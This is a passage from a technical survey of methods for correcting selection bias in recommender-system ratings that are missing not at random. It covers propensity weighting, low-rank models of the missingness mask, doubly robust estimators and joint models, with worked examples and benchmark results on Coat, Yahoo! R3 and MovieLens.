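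The simplest way to limit large weights is clipping, which replaces every propensity below a chosen floor with the floor itself. Ha and colleagues instead raise each estimated propensity to a power between 0 and 1, chosen separately for each entry. A power of 1 gives ordinary IPS, and a power of 0 sets the weight to 1. With a power of one half, a propensity of 0.05 becomes 0.22, and the weight falls from 20 to about 4.5.

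None of this helps an analyst who knows little about the propensities. Saito considers it almost impossible to estimate them correctly in practice and found that the results depend heavily on the model used to estimate them. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still describes setting them as a major challenge.

### Fitting the table with weights

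The same weights can correct a model's training as well as its evaluation. Suppose all the liked films in the example deserve five stars, all the disliked ones deserve one star, and the model predicts the same number for every entry. The number with the smallest squared error on the 55 observed ratings is their average, 4.64. With IPS weights, the best number is 3, the average of the whole table.

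Schnabel and colleagues do this with a full matrix factorisation. Their model predicts each rating as

*Ŷ* = *v*·*w* + *a* + *b* + *c*,

where *v* and *w* are the latent factors of the viewer and the film, and *v*·*w* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The other terms are offsets, *a* for the viewer, *b* for the film and *c* for the whole table. The weighted fit chooses all of these to minimise

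Σ (*Y* − *Ŷ*)²/*p* + λ(‖*V*‖² + ‖*W*‖²).

The first sum runs over the observed entries. In the second part, ‖*V*‖² and ‖*W*‖² are the sums of the squares of all the latent factors, and λ sets how strongly large factors are penalised, so that the model does not just fit noise. Apart from the division by *p*, this is ordinary matrix factorisation, and existing software can solve it with little change. The weights matter when the model cannot fit every entry well, because they determine which errors count most.

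The analyst still has to choose λ and the number of latent factors. To do this, Schnabel and colleagues split the observed ratings into four parts, trained on three and tested on the fourth. They also weighted the test ratings, which removes the selection bias in the test part if the propensities are right. After the split, an entry with propensity *p* has a 3*p*/4 chance of being in the training parts and a *p*/4 chance of being in the test part, so the weights have to be based on these probabilities.

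The two-line proof does not cover the fitted model, because fitting selects the candidate with the lowest estimated error on one mask, and that estimate is probably low partly by chance. Schnabel and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound that holds for every candidate at once, assuming a finite list of candidates and independent observations. This bound widens with the logarithm of the number of candidates and, like the earlier bound, with the inverse squares of the propensities.

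### The results of 2016

In the MovieLens simulation, Schnabel and colleagues varied the strength of selection while using known propensities. Weighted factorisation consistently had a lower squared error than unweighted factorisation. They then replaced the known propensities with estimates based on smaller and smaller random samples of ratings. Even with poor estimates, IPS always estimated the predictors' performance at least as accurately as the unweighted average did.

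Estimated propensities sometimes worked better than the true ones. This can happen because an estimated propensity adjusts for chance variation in how many entries are observed. In the 200-entry example, suppose the analyst knows that the table contains 100 disliked entries and sees seven of them. With the true propensity of 0.05, the IPS estimate is 0.7. If he instead estimates the propensity as 7/100, each of the seven entries gets a weight of 100/7, so the weights add up to 100 and the estimate is 0.5.

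A reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, asked whether the robustness was an artefact of the simulation. The objection has some force, because the simulated propensity depended only on the number of stars, and the method used to estimate it assumed this. The test therefore shows what happens when the random sample is too small, but not what happens when the model of the propensities is wrong.

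The tests on real ratings do not have this advantage. For Coat, the data from the simulated shop, Schnabel and colleagues trained on the 6,960 self-selected ratings and tested on the 4,640 random ones. They estimated the propensities by logistic regression, predicting whether a person had rated a coat from recorded details such as the person's age group and the coat's colour. For Yahoo! R3, they estimated one propensity for each number of stars. The table gives the mean squared error on the random ratings.

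| Method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted factorisation | 1.202 | 1.891 |
| Weighted factorisation | 1.093 | 0.989 |
| Bayesian model that assumes MAR | 1.220 | 2.166 |
| Bayesian model that allows MNAR | 1.214 | 2.175 |

Weighting reduced the squared error by 9 per cent on Coat and by 48 per cent on Yahoo! R3. The two Bayesian models, by José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, did slightly worse than unweighted factorisation on this measure, even though Schnabel and colleagues gave them an advantage by choosing the models' settings using the test ratings. On Yahoo! R3, an earlier model by Benjamin Marlin and Richard Zemel had a lower mean absolute error than weighted factorisation (0.770 compared with 0.810), but its squared error, 1.115, was higher.

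In the Yahoo! R3 comparison, the weighted method used information that the unweighted method lacked. Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities from 5 per cent of the random test ratings, about 2,700, and measured the error on the other 95 per cent. This sample gave the weighted method the true proportions of ones, twos and so on. Listeners rated random songs much lower than songs they had chosen, so part of the gain may come from lowering predictions overall rather than from predicting individual taste better. The published errors do not separate these two effects.

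Another ICML reviewer called the need for random ratings a significant limitation, since the real MovieLens and Netflix data contain none. The Coat weights did not need random ratings, but they depend on the assumption that the recorded details explain which coats people chose to rate. If people also avoided coats for unrecorded reasons that affected their ratings, the weights would not remove all of the bias.

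## What can be learned from the pattern of missing entries?

Weighting requires propensities, which the analyst has to estimate when people choose what to rate. The mask is the one complete set of data available for this. The Coat dataset has only 6,960 self-selected ratings, but its mask has 87,000 entries, one for every pair of a person and a coat.

However, each mask entry is a single yes-or-no draw that the analyst cannot repeat. A propensity of 0.9 usually produces a one, but a propensity of 0.1 also does so a tenth of the time. The analyst therefore has to pool entries that are assumed to have similar propensities. The methods differ in which entries they pool and what other data they need.

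### From star values to low-rank masks

Naive Bayes pools all entries with the same rating. By Bayes' rule, the propensity of an entry with *r* stars is

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *r*) = P(*Y* = *r* | *D* = 1) × P(*D* = 1) / P(*Y* = *r*).

Suppose 5 per cent of the table's entries are observed, 30 per cent of the observed ratings are fives, and fives make up 10 per cent of the whole table. The propensity of a five is then 0.30 × 0.05/0.10 = 0.15. The analyst can calculate the first two numbers from the observed data, but needs a small random sample of ratings to estimate the third. The five LaunchCast propensities were calculated this way. A very small sample may contain no fives, which would make the denominator zero, so Schnabel and colleagues used a smoothed count in their tests with small samples.

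Naive Bayes can correct for selection on the realised value because it uses the rating itself. The analyst needs propensities only for the observed entries, whose ratings are known. But the method gives every rating of five the same propensity, whether the film is a blockbuster or an obscure documentary.

Logistic regression needs recorded details of the viewers and films instead of a random sample of ratings. Schnabel and colleagues write the propensity as σ(*w*·*X* + β + γ), where *X* holds the details, *w* holds their weights, and β and γ are offsets for the film and the viewer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The method assumes that, given the details and offsets, whether the viewer rates the film doesn't depend on the rating or on anything unrecorded. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025)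 replaces naive Bayes with logistic regression so that none of the methods it compares uses randomly chosen ratings.

An analyst with neither a random sample nor recorded details can still estimate propensities by counting observed entries. The simplest estimate of an entry's propensity is the fraction of its row that is observed, which *Inference for Low-rank Completion without Sample Splitting* (2023) uses to weight a low-rank fit. The analyst can also multiply the observed fractions of the entry's row and column, then divide by the observed fraction of the whole table. The resulting table of propensities has rank one, but it can contain values above 1, which are impossible for probabilities. For example, if a viewer rates half the films, half the viewers rate a certain film, and 5 per cent of the table is observed, the formula gives that viewer's entry for that film a propensity of 5.

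A more serious problem is that row and column shares cannot represent taste. Suppose half the viewers are horror fans, half are romance fans, and half the films belong to each genre. Each viewer rates 40 per cent of the films in her favourite genre and 2 per cent of the others. Every row and column is then 21 per cent full, so the product gives 0.21 for every entry. If viewers give four stars to films in their favourite genre and two stars to the rest, the observed ratings average 3.9, while the whole table averages 3. Because every entry gets the same weight, the weighted average is still 3.9. Logistic regression with only viewer and film offsets gives the same result.

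The true propensities in this example form a table with two distinct rows, one for each kind of fan, so it has rank two. A model that allows rank two can find the values 0.40 and 0.02 from the mask alone, and weighting the ratings by their inverses, 2.5 and 50, brings the average back to 3. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018), by Xiaojun Mao, Raymond Wong and Song Xi Chen, generalises the earlier rank-one models by estimating a low-rank model of the mask, and then weights the ratings by the inverse of the estimated propensities.

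### Ma and Chen's method, step by step

Ma and Chen published a similar method in 2019. They begin by giving each entry a number *A* and setting its propensity to σ(*A*). They then look for the table of *A*s that makes the observed mask most probable, by maximising

Σ [*D* log σ(*A*) + (1 − *D*) log(1 − σ(*A*))]

over all entries.

Without further limits, the best fit would push every propensity towards one where the mask has a one and towards zero where it has a zero. All the observed entries would then have a weight of one, so the weighting would have no effect. Ma and Chen therefore impose two constraints. The first limits the size of each *A*, which keeps the propensities away from zero and one. The second limits the table's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Any table is a sum of rank-one tables, and the singular values measure how large each of these is. A limit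 on the nuclear norm favours tables built from a few strong patterns, and is much easier to compute with than a limit on the rank.

Mark Davenport and colleagues designed the algorithm to fill gaps in tables of yes-or-no answers. The mask has no gaps, so Ma and Chen use the algorithm only to smooth the mask's zeros and ones into probabilities. Finally, they divide each squared error by the entry's estimated propensity and fit the ratings using whatever method the analyst prefers.

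The masks of Coat and MovieLens-100K have visible blocks once their rows and columns are sorted, which supports the low-rank assumption. For instance, one group of MovieLens users tends to rate action, adventure, musical, science-fiction and war films but not documentaries.

Their theorem has two parts. Let the table have *m* rows and *n* columns, and let τ be the limit on the nuclear norm after dividing it by √(*mn*). With high probability, the average squared error of the estimated propensities is at most

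4*e*τ(1/√*m* + 1/√*n*).

In the second part, the difference between the weighted error of a table of predictions and the true average error shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(1/4) + 1/*n*^(1/4), plus a smaller term. Halving the main term requires sixteen times as many rows and sixteen times as many columns.

The theorem requires independent observations, bounded ratings and propensities above some fixed positive number. The main term of the second bound is divided by the product of the smallest true propensity and the smallest estimated propensity. This multiplies the term by 400 if both are 0.05 and by 10,000 if both are 0.01. If either is zero, the bound is infinite.

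The theorem shows that the method works in the limit, but its error bounds are too loose to be useful for tables of ordinary size. If every propensity is 0.05, τ must be at least about 3. For 10,000 viewers and 10,000 films, the first bound then allows an average squared error of 0.65, whereas guessing 0.5 for every propensity guarantees an error of at most 0.25.

The method also covers only selection that does not depend on an entry's noise. Ma and Chen's model makes this assumption about each entry's probability of being observed, so weights based on the mask cannot correct for selection on the realised value, which includes the noise.

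### How well mask-based weights performed

Ma and Chen first tested their method on two artificial tables of 200 by 300 entries, one built to suit naive Bayes and the other to suit logistic regression. In each table, the method it was built to suit estimated the propensities best. In the second table, the average squared error was 0.0002 for logistic regression, 0.0119 for the low-rank mask and 0.0150 for naive Bayes.

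Better propensities did not lead to more accurate predicted ratings there. An ordinary factorisation with offsets had an error of 0.139 both without weights and with weights from the low-rank mask, and 0.147 with weights from logistic regression. This is probably because Ma and Chen generated the ratings and the propensities from separate random numbers. The mask was uneven but not systematically related to the ratings, so the weights had little bias to remove and could mostly add variance.

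The Coat dataset is a better test because it includes ratings of randomly chosen coats. The table gives the mean squared error on those ratings for six methods of fitting the ratings matrix, each with and without weights.

| Fitting method | No weights | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Low-rank mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 1.000 | 1.034 | 1.025 | 0.999 |
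| SVD (factorisation with offsets) | 1.203 | 1.246 | 1.234 | 1.202 |
| SVD++ | 1.208 | 1.488 | 1.418 | 1.248 |
| Soft-Impute (nuclear norm penalty) | 1.064 | 1.052 | 1.069 | 0.998 |
| Max-norm constraint | 1.168 | 1.460 | 1.537 | 1.471 |
| Weighted trace norm | 1.396 | 1.329 | 1.340 | 1.396 |

Weights from the low-rank mask reduced Soft-Impute's error by about 6 per cent, made almost no difference to three other methods and made two worse, one by 26 per cent. They usually did less harm than the other weights and needed no extra data, but these results don't support weighting as a general remedy. The choice of fitting method mattered more. The best unweighted method had an error of 1.000, compared with 1.093 for the weighted factorisation of Schnabel and colleagues on the same data.

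On MovieLens-100K, weighting reduced the error of probabilistic matrix factorisation from 0.896 to 0.845. The test ratings were held out from the same self-selected ratings, so the lower error does not show that the weights removed selection bias. Ma and Chen also report a weighted test error, but they estimated its weights with their own method.

### When the propensity is a function of the expected rating

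Ma and Chen model the mask without using the ratings. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee (2021), in *Matrix Completion with Data-Dependent Missingness Probabilities*, instead assume that an entry with expected value *m* has propensity *f*(*m*), where *f* is an unknown function that is the same for all viewers and films. This is the simplest form of selection on the signal, because the propensity depends only on the expected rating.

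The analyst rescales the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and puts a zero in every gap. A rating *m* is observed with probability *f*(*m*), so the expected value of its cell in the zero-filled table is *m* × *f*(*m*). The expected value of the same cell in the mask, which marks observed entries with 1 and missing ones with 0, is *f*(*m*). Dividing the first expected value by the second gives *m*, so the analyst doesn't need to know *f*.

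In one of their simulations, *f*(*m*) = 0.5*m*² + 0.3, so viewers are more likely to rate films they feel strongly about. An entry with *m* = 0.8 has a propensity of 0.62 and a zero-filled expected value of 0.496. Dividing the second by the first recovers 0.8. A method designed for MCAR data would instead divide every cell by the share of the whole table that is filled, about 0.467. This would give 1.06 for the same entry, which is outside the rating scale, and 0.14 for an entry with *m* = 0.2.

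The analyst does not see the expected values, only one draw in each cell, so he has to remove the randomness before he divides. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee do this for each table separately:

1. Split the table into rank-one pieces and find their singular values.
2. Keep only the pieces whose singular value exceeds 2.02 times the square root of the longer side. Random noise alone rarely produces a larger one.
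3. Add up the remaining pieces and limit the result to values between −1 and 1.

They then divide the cleaned zero-filled table by the cleaned mask, cell by cell, and limit the result to the same range. They enter a zero where the cleaned mask is exactly zero. The user does not have to choose a rank or a penalty.

The fixed threshold makes the method unsuitable for very sparse tables. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and a propensity of 0.05 everywhere. The constant pattern in its mask has a singular value of about 50, which is below the threshold of 64. The method therefore discards the pattern and estimates every propensity as zero.

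### Why the mask is nearly low rank

The cleaning step works only if both expected tables are close to low rank. The ratings are low rank by assumption, but applying a function to every entry can raise the rank. For example, squaring each entry of a rank-two table generally gives a table of rank three, and more complicated functions can raise it much further.

Bhattacharya and Chatterjee show that the result is still close to low rank. For example, in a rank-one table, each viewer and each film might have one latent factor between −1 and 1. Rounding every factor to the nearest tenth leaves only 21 possible values, so the viewers and the films each fall into at most 21 groups. The table computed from the rounded factors consists of blocks with a single value in each, and every entry is within 0.1 of the original.

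Applying *f* to the rounded table keeps equal entries equal, so the blocks remain and the rank is at most 21. The argument also requires that *f* has no sudden jumps. If *f* changes at most *L* times as fast as its input, the rounded propensities differ from the true ones by at most 0.1*L*. The same argument applies to *m* × *f*(*m*). The number of groups stays the same as the table grows, so the rank becomes small relative to the table's size.

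This argument is about very large tables, because rounding each of five latent factors to tenths allows 21⁵ groups, about four million. The main theorem therefore shows that the error goes to zero as the table grows, but gives no practical rate.

The theorem also requires that *f* is not zero at any value that occurs in the table. If viewers never rate films they expect to find terrible, both cleaned tables are close to zero for those films, so their ratio is uninformative. Small propensities also loosen the error bound, which contains a factor of 1/*d*² when *f* is never below *d*. Reducing *d* from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this factor by 100.

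### Simulations of the ratio method

In 500-by-500 tables with expected ratings spread evenly between −1 and 1, the ratio method had a lower squared error than the uncorrected method at every rank.

| Method | Rank 4 | Rank 6 | Rank 8 | Rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Ratio | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.033 |

Predicting zero for every entry would give an error of about 0.333, so both methods recovered most of the table. The ratio method's advantage may come partly from the step that limits its results to the scale. If this simulation used the *f* given above, an uncorrected method applied to a very large table would have an error of about 0.053 without that step and about 0.008 with it. The reported errors are close to 0.053.

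The tables were also much fuller than real ratings data, with nearly half the entries observed. The error was much lower in larger tables. At rank 7, Bhattacharya and Chatterjee found an error of 0.123 in a 100 by 100 table and 0.011 in a 500 by 500 table.

A second method, tested against the ratio method, looks for the table with the smallest nuclear norm that matches every observed entry exactly. Without noise, it recovered the 500 by 500 table almost perfectly, but took two and a half hours, compared with 0.85 seconds for the ratio method. It failed when the data were noisy. In a test where every observed entry was a 0 or a 1 and the expected value was a probability, its error was 0.112, compared with 0.017 for the ratio method and about 0.083 for predicting 0.5 everywhere.

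### Estimating the function itself

After estimating the table, the analyst can also estimate *f*. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee group all entries, observed and missing, into narrow intervals by their estimated value. They then estimate *f* in each interval as the share of its entries that are observed. If 2,000 entries have an estimated value between 0.50 and 0.54 and 900 of them are observed, the estimate is 0.45. In their simulations, data with a constant *f* gave a nearly flat curve, so they suggest using the curve to check whether the data are MNAR.

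A curve that isn't flat is harder to interpret. On FilmTrust, which has 35,497 ratings of 2,071 films by 1,508 users, the estimated propensity rises with the rating but dips near the top. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee suggest that the dip may occur because the best films are classics that people saw long ago. On Jester, a collection of jokes rated by 73,421 people, the curve is an inverted U, which Bhattacharya and Chatterjee call mysterious.

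An older model produced a similar dip for the highest rating in EachMovie, which its designers found "somewhat suspect". In LaunchCast, where ratings of randomly selected songs provided a direct check, the propensity was instead highest for five stars. The dips could therefore come from the models. For example, if films differ in popularity, a single function of the expected rating has to account for those differences too.

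### Early joint models

The methods so far use the mask to correct the ratings, but the mask can also add information to them. If a viewer has rated forty horror films and no romances, an analyst can guess her taste before looking at her scores. Joint models use this information by modeling the ratings and the mask with the same latent factors.

The EachMovie result came from one of the first such models for ratings. In *Unsupervised Learning with Non-Ignorable Missing Data*, Marlin, Roweis and Zemel sort viewers into clusters with similar tastes and add a model of which ratings they reveal. In the simpler version, the propensity depends only on the number of stars. The fuller version adds an effect for each combination of item and cluster, to account for cases such as a blockbuster that almost everyone rates. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each viewer's cluster and missing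 ratings from the current model and updating the model to fit those estimates.

When the researchers generated data from the simpler version, the error of both versions over the whole table stayed nearly constant as selection grew stronger. For a model that ignored selection, error over the whole table rose while error on the observed ratings fell.

The simpler version failed when the data included item effects. Its estimates implied that viewers reveal practically every rating of two or more, so all the missing ratings had to be ones. The same thing happened on EachMovie. Some items had far more ratings than others, and the model could account for this only through star values. Without ratings of randomly chosen items, a joint model can fit the observed data well and still be badly wrong about the missing entries. Marlin and colleagues recognised that they could not test this on existing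 data, and proposed letting people rate music freely and then asking them to rate random songs. LaunchCast later provided such a study.

### A joint low-rank model

*Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clusters with latent factors and lets the analyst choose how many the two tables share. One low-rank model gives the expected ratings, and a second models the mask, using the logistic function σ to convert its values into propensities. Both models include an offset for each viewer.

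Some influences, such as a viewer's liking for horror, affect both the ratings and the mask, while others affect only one. Chen and colleagues mention cinematography, which may affect only the rating, and availability on a streaming service, which may affect only the decision to watch. They therefore give each viewer one combined list of *r* numbers. The viewer's factors for both the ratings and the mask are weighted combinations of these numbers. Each film also has a combined list.

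The length of the list, *r*, determines how much the two models share. Suppose the ratings need 6 factors and the mask needs 8. If *r* = 14, the two sets of factors share nothing. If *r* = 11, they share three dimensions. If *r* = 8, the mask's factors contain everything about the viewer that matters for her ratings.

The fit minimises

*w* × ½ Σ *D*(*Y* − *Ŷ*)² + (1 − *w*) × (negative log-likelihood of the mask),

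where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the relative importance of the two parts. A further penalty only picks out one of many equivalent ways to write the same solution. The first part is the ordinary squared error on the observed ratings, without inverse propensities. The mask affects the predicted ratings only through the shared factors.

The algorithm first fits the two models separately, combines their factors into a starting point, and then refines all the factors together in small steps. Chen and colleagues prove that this reaches a good solution if the starting point is close enough and the smallest propensity is not too small for the size of the table. They also assume that the mask entries are independent given the factors and that the noise in the ratings is independent of the mask. The second assumption rules out selection on the realised value, as in Ma and Chen's model.

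With the strength and overlap of the factors held fixed, the average squared error is then of order

(*p*max/*p*min²) × *K*/min(*n*, *m*),

where *p*max and *p*min are the largest and smallest propensities, *K* is the larger number of factors, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of rows and columns. If every propensity falls to a tenth of its value, the bound becomes ten times as large. Fitting the ratings alone has an error of the same order. Sharing factors reduces the number of unknowns only by a constant fraction, so any gain from the mask is a constant factor and does not grow with the table.

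Simulations by Chen and colleagues support this. The simulated tables had 300 to 1,500 rows, with about 15 or 35 per cent of entries observed. Joint and separate fitting had almost identical errors when the two models shared nothing, and joint fitting helped more as the models shared more. The benefit was most noticeable in small tables with about 15 per cent of entries observed, where a model fitted to the ratings alone tends to fit noise.

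They also tested the joint model on MovieLens-100K. After they removed films with fewer than ten ratings, 97,953 ratings of 1,152 films by 943 users remained, filling about 9 per cent of the table. They held out a fifth of the ratings at a time and hid the corresponding mask entries, since a visible one would have revealed that the user had rated the film. To keep the mask balanced, they also hid a random fifth of its zeros. Cross-validation chose 8 factors for the ratings and 10 for the mask, with combined lists of 12 numbers for each user and 10 for each film. The ratings and the mask therefore share six user factors and eight film factors. On all five test sets, the joint model's typical error was more than 0.02 stars lower than that of every competing method.

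The shared factors also predicted users' age and gender significantly better than factors from the ratings alone, which suggests that a person's choice of films reflects more about them than their star ratings do.

### Is weighting worth its variance when few entries are observed?

Chen and colleagues argue that weighting by estimated propensities often isn't worthwhile. Their theoretical argument concerns the ratio *p*max/*p*min in their error bound, which weighting could remove if the analyst knew the true propensities. In practice the analyst has to estimate them, and when most are close to zero, small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the weights. Mao, Wong and Chen limit the most extreme estimates to prevent this, but the limit makes their model of the mask less accurate, and their error bound with estimated propensities still contains the ratio.

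The experiments also showed little benefit from weighting. In the simulations, when data were plentiful, Mao, Wong and Chen's weighted method was only slightly better than Soft-Impute, which ignores the mask, and it was no better otherwise. On MovieLens it was slightly worse than Soft-Impute.

Both comparisons favour the unweighted methods, though, because the simulated ratings are low rank and the noise is independent of the mask. A low-rank model can then fit both the frequently and the rarely rated entries, which leaves little bias for weights to remove. Weights are useful when the model is too simple to fit some entries well without fitting others poorly. The joint method also received the correct numbers of factors, an advantage that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

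The MovieLens comparison has the opposite problem. Real ratings need not be low rank, so weights might help predict the missing ones, but the test covers only films that users chose to rate. Weighting reduces accuracy somewhat on such films to improve it on films that users rarely rate, and the test measures only the reduction. Chen and colleagues say they aim to predict ratings for films that users have never seen, and held-out ratings from the same users cannot show how accurate those predictions are.

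The argument about variance still holds, and the mixed results on Coat, where 8 per cent of the entries were observed and the test entries were chosen at random, also suggest that estimated weights are an unreliable remedy. When few entries are observed and a low-rank model fits well, it is probably better to share factors between the ratings and the mask than to use the mask to estimate weights. When the model is clearly too simple, omitting the weights leaves a bias that more data will not reduce. If people decide whether to post a rating after seeing how much they liked the film, neither approach is enough, because both assume that the mask is independent of the noise.

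## What does adding predicted errors gain, and how do the methods compare on real ratings?

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) does not use any guess the analyst could make about the missing entries. In the 200-entry example, a mask with no disliked entries gives an estimate of zero, even if the analyst has good reason to think the predictor does badly on disliked films. A doubly robust estimator starts from such a guess and corrects it using the weighted observations.

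### The estimate and its bias

Let δ̂ be the predicted error of an entry, which the analyst has to supply for every entry in the table. The doubly robust estimate of the average error is

(1/*N*) Σ [δ̂ + *D*(δ − δ̂)/*p̂*].

The first term is the average predicted error over the whole table. The second applies IPS to the amount by which each predicted error was wrong, using only observed entries. Setting every δ̂ to zero reduces the estimator to ordinary IPS.

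To find the bias, replace *D* by its average, *p*. An entry then contributes δ̂ + *p*(δ − δ̂)/*p̂* on average, where it should contribute δ. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over the table gives

bias = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *p*/*p̂*)(δ − δ̂).

As before, the bias is the true value minus the expected estimate. Each of its terms multiplies a mistake in the propensity by a mistake in the predicted error, so the bias is zero if either all the propensities or all the predicted errors are right.

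In the 200-entry example, suppose the analyst correctly predicts an error of 0 for liked films, but predicts 0.8 for disliked films, where the true error is 1. The average predicted error is 0.4. Each observed disliked entry adds 0.2 × 20/200 = 0.02, and the expected number of these entries is five, so the estimate averages 0.5. A mask with no disliked entries now gives 0.4, compared with 0 without the predictions, and a mask with eleven gives 0.62, compared with 1.1.

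| | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, correct propensity (0.05) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Average estimate, mistaken propensity (0.1) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The analyst could also skip the weights and fill each gap with its predicted error. That would give 0.405 on average, and a larger table would not bring the average closer to 0.5.

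Bad predictions can make the estimate worse than IPS. If the analyst predicts an error of 2.5 for disliked films, the standard deviation rises to 0.33, and the average estimate with the mistaken propensity of 0.1 is 0.875. The safe range is fairly wide, though. Wang, Zhang and colleagues show in *Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random*, the slides for their 2019 conference paper, that their bound on the estimate's random variation is tighter than the one for IPS if every predicted error is between zero and twice the true error.

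### Training the two models together

The analyst still needs a source of predicted errors. One older approach, which the slides credit to Harald Steck, assumes in effect that every missing rating equals some constant, and takes the distance between the model's prediction and that constant as the error. Wang and colleagues train a second model to predict the errors instead. The errors change whenever the rating model changes, so they train the two models together:

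1. The rating model minimises the doubly robust estimate, Σ [δ̂ + *D*(δ − δ̂)/*p̂*].
2. The error model minimises Σ *D*(δ̂ − δ)²/*p̂*, a weighted squared distance between predicted and actual errors on the observed entries.

They tested the result on the random ratings in Coat and Yahoo! R3. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted factorisation | 1.257 | 1.891 |
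| IPS | 1.093 | 0.989 |
| Joint training without propensities | 1.136 | 1.256 |
| Doubly robust joint training | 0.990 | 0.966 |

Adding predicted errors reduced the squared error by 9 per cent on Coat and 2 per cent on Yahoo! R3 compared with IPS. Both IPS figures match those in Schnabel and colleagues' 2016 paper to three decimals, so Wang and colleagues probably took them from there and did not retune IPS. If so, the Yahoo! R3 figure for IPS also depends on propensities that Schnabel and colleagues estimated from random ratings.

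On two other data sets, Amazon and Movie, where the test ratings were self-selected, joint training without propensities had a slightly lower squared error than the doubly robust version (0.868 against 0.871 on Amazon, 0.767 against 0.782 on Movie). Using propensities to weight the test errors reversed the order on both, so which result to believe depends on how much one trusts those propensities.

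### Small propensities

The variance of the doubly robust estimate is

(1/*N*²) Σ *p*(1 − *p*)(δ − δ̂)²/*p̂*².

Good predictions shrink (δ − δ̂)², but the variance still has *p̂*² in its denominator, so it is unbounded, as with IPS. *StableDR*, a paper on a stabilised version of the method, shows that extremely small propensities can also make the bias unbounded.

One remedy is to make the predicted errors most accurate where a mistake would cost most. *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2021) introduces a variant called MRDR, whose error model minimises the variance itself. An analyst who sees only the observed entries can estimate that variance, up to a constant, by

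Σ *D*(1 − *p̂*)(δ − δ̂)²/*p̂*².

Only the error model's weights change, from 1/*p̂* to (1 − *p̂*)/*p̂*². An entry with a propensity of 0.5 has a weight of 2 either way, but for an entry with a propensity of 0.05, the weight rises from 20 to 380. The new weights therefore trade some accuracy on often-observed entries for accuracy on rarely observed ones. But the model has few rarely observed entries to learn from, and a handful of them can dominate the fit.

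### Predicted errors learned from the same biased ratings

Double robustness gives two chances of being right, but joint training links them. The error model learns only from observed entries, weighted by the estimated propensities. If the propensities are wrong for some kind of film, those films also get the wrong weight when the error model is trained. Both factors in the bias formula can then be large for the same entries.

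Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Minimax Optimization Framework for Propensity Score Estimation in Debiased Recommendation*, try to make the propensities accurate where the predicted errors are poor. They start from the bias for the mask that actually occurred,

(1/*N*) |Σ (*D* − *p̂*)(δ − δ̂)/*p̂*|.

Nobody can compute this, because δ is unknown for the missing entries. Zheng and colleagues replace the unknown part, (δ − δ̂)/*p̂*, with a weight *w* and guard against the worst case. They sort the entries into bins by estimated propensity, then train a neural network to choose the weights that maximize |Σ *w*(*D* − *p̂*)|, added up over the bins. They train the propensity model to keep the same quantity small while still fitting the mask.

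The 200-entry example shows why this can work. With the mistaken propensity of 0.1, the analyst expects ten disliked entries and sees about five, so *D* − *p̂* adds up to −5 over the disliked films. The relevant weight is 0.2/0.1 = 2, and 2 × 5/200 = 0.05, which is exactly the bias. The analyst can see the shortfall from the mask alone, so the propensity model can correct it without using any of the missing ratings. But the weights depend only on recorded features of the viewer and the film, so if the mask depends on the noise in the ratings, the method cannot detect this.

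Zheng and colleagues tested this on a filled-in MovieLens table, with true propensities ranging from 0.4 for five-star ratings to about 0.026 for one- or two-star ratings. Their method reduced the bias of joint training from 0.064 to 0.024 and its variance by 89 per cent. A variant designed only to reduce bias had slightly lower bias (0.022) but nearly four times the variance. Another, designed to balance the recorded features of observed and missing entries, raised the bias to 0.186, which shows that improving one property of the propensities can badly worsen another.

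### Hidden causes of both watching and liking

Suppose a friend who knows a viewer's taste recommends a film to her. She is then more likely to watch it and more likely to enjoy it. If nobody records the recommendation, her observed ratings will be too high even after the analyst accounts for everything on record. Weights based on recorded details cannot correct this, and the predicted errors do not help either, because the error model is trained on the same inflated ratings.

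*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* models the hidden link directly. Each entry has a selection score *s* and an expected rating *m*, both computed from recorded information. The entry is observed if *s* + *U* is above zero, and its rating is *m* + *V*, where *U* and *V* are random. The paper assumes that *U* and *V* are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ, which the analyst estimates along with the rest of the model.

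Even a moderate correlation matters when few entries are observed. If ρ is 0.5 and an entry has a propensity of 0.05, its rating, when observed, averages about 1.03 above *m*, which is roughly one standard deviation of the noise.

The method chooses *s*, *m* and ρ to maximise the likelihood. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, a missing entry contributes Φ(−*s*). An observed rating *y* contributes the normal density of *y* − *m* multiplied by

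Φ([*s* + ρ(*y* − *m*)]/√(1 − ρ²)).

If ρ is zero, this factor does not contain the rating, and the rating model becomes an ordinary fit. If ρ is positive, the model attributes part of an unusually high observed rating to selection and lowers *m*. For yes-or-no ratings, the likelihood has no closed form, so the method approximates it with random draws.

In a simulation based on MovieLens with ρ = 0.6, the squared error on a random test set was 3.61 for an uncorrected model, 3.41 for IPS, 3.26 for the doubly robust method and 1.52 for the likelihood method. With ρ near zero, IPS and the doubly robust method did better than the likelihood method. The simulated noise was normal, as the likelihood method assumes, so the test shows only that the correction works when that assumption holds. In real data, the analyst never sees the noise in the missing ratings and has to assume the shape of its distribution.

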